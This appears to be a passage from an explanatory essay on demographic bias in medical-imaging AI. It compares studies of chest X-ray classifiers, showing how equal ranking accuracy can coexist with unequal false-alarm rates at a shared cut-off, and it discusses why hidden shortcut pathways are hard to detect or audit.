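Kim and colleagues found no link between how much an encoder's diagnoses depended on race and how much their accuracy differed between races. They measured how well the scores rank sick patients above healthy ones, while Yang and colleagues counted errors at a cut-off score, so the two studies' results don't necessarily conflict.

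If a classifier scores every patient in one group slightly higher, the ranking within that group is unchanged, but more of its healthy patients cross a cut-off that all groups share. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals. At neither hospital did any classifier show a statistically significant difference between races in how well it ranked patients, but the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap between the races with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, it was 6.

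The pattern also appeared with an encoder with random weights, so it does not require an encoder that has learned to represent race. Lotfinia and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also caution that finding no significant difference in ranking does not prove equality. In Boston, a typical classifier's AUC had to differ by about 0.08 between races for the test to detect it. They advise examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model.

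Some of the differences might reflect scans that are hard for anyone to read. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that one leading chest X-ray model's diagnoses differed more between groups than those of board-certified radiologists, which makes this explanation less likely for that model.

### Faults without an answer key

The hospital software shows that a hidden pathway can arise unintentionally from a target that most of the industry considered reasonable, and can affect who receives care. An experiment with coloured digits or an audit of planted flaws can't establish that. But in a real system, nobody knows which hidden pathways exist. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) applied 13 detection methods to representations of medical images, and three of them raised an alarm every time. On Stanford X-rays from patients with the same diagnosis,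 on average only three or four of the other ten detected sex or race. A reader cannot tell whether the methods that raised no alarm were right or missed something.

Even the health measure used to expose the cost software has this weakness. Medical records include a chronic illness only after it is diagnosed, so they may miss illnesses in patients with less access to care. The true disparity at the cut-off could therefore be larger than one illness per patient.

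Nobody can tell from these cases what share of such faults go unnoticed. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and training target, as well as data on patients' later health. They describe that combination as rare because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. If nobody can link a system's scores to a separate record of what happened to people, a similar fault could continue unnoticed for years.
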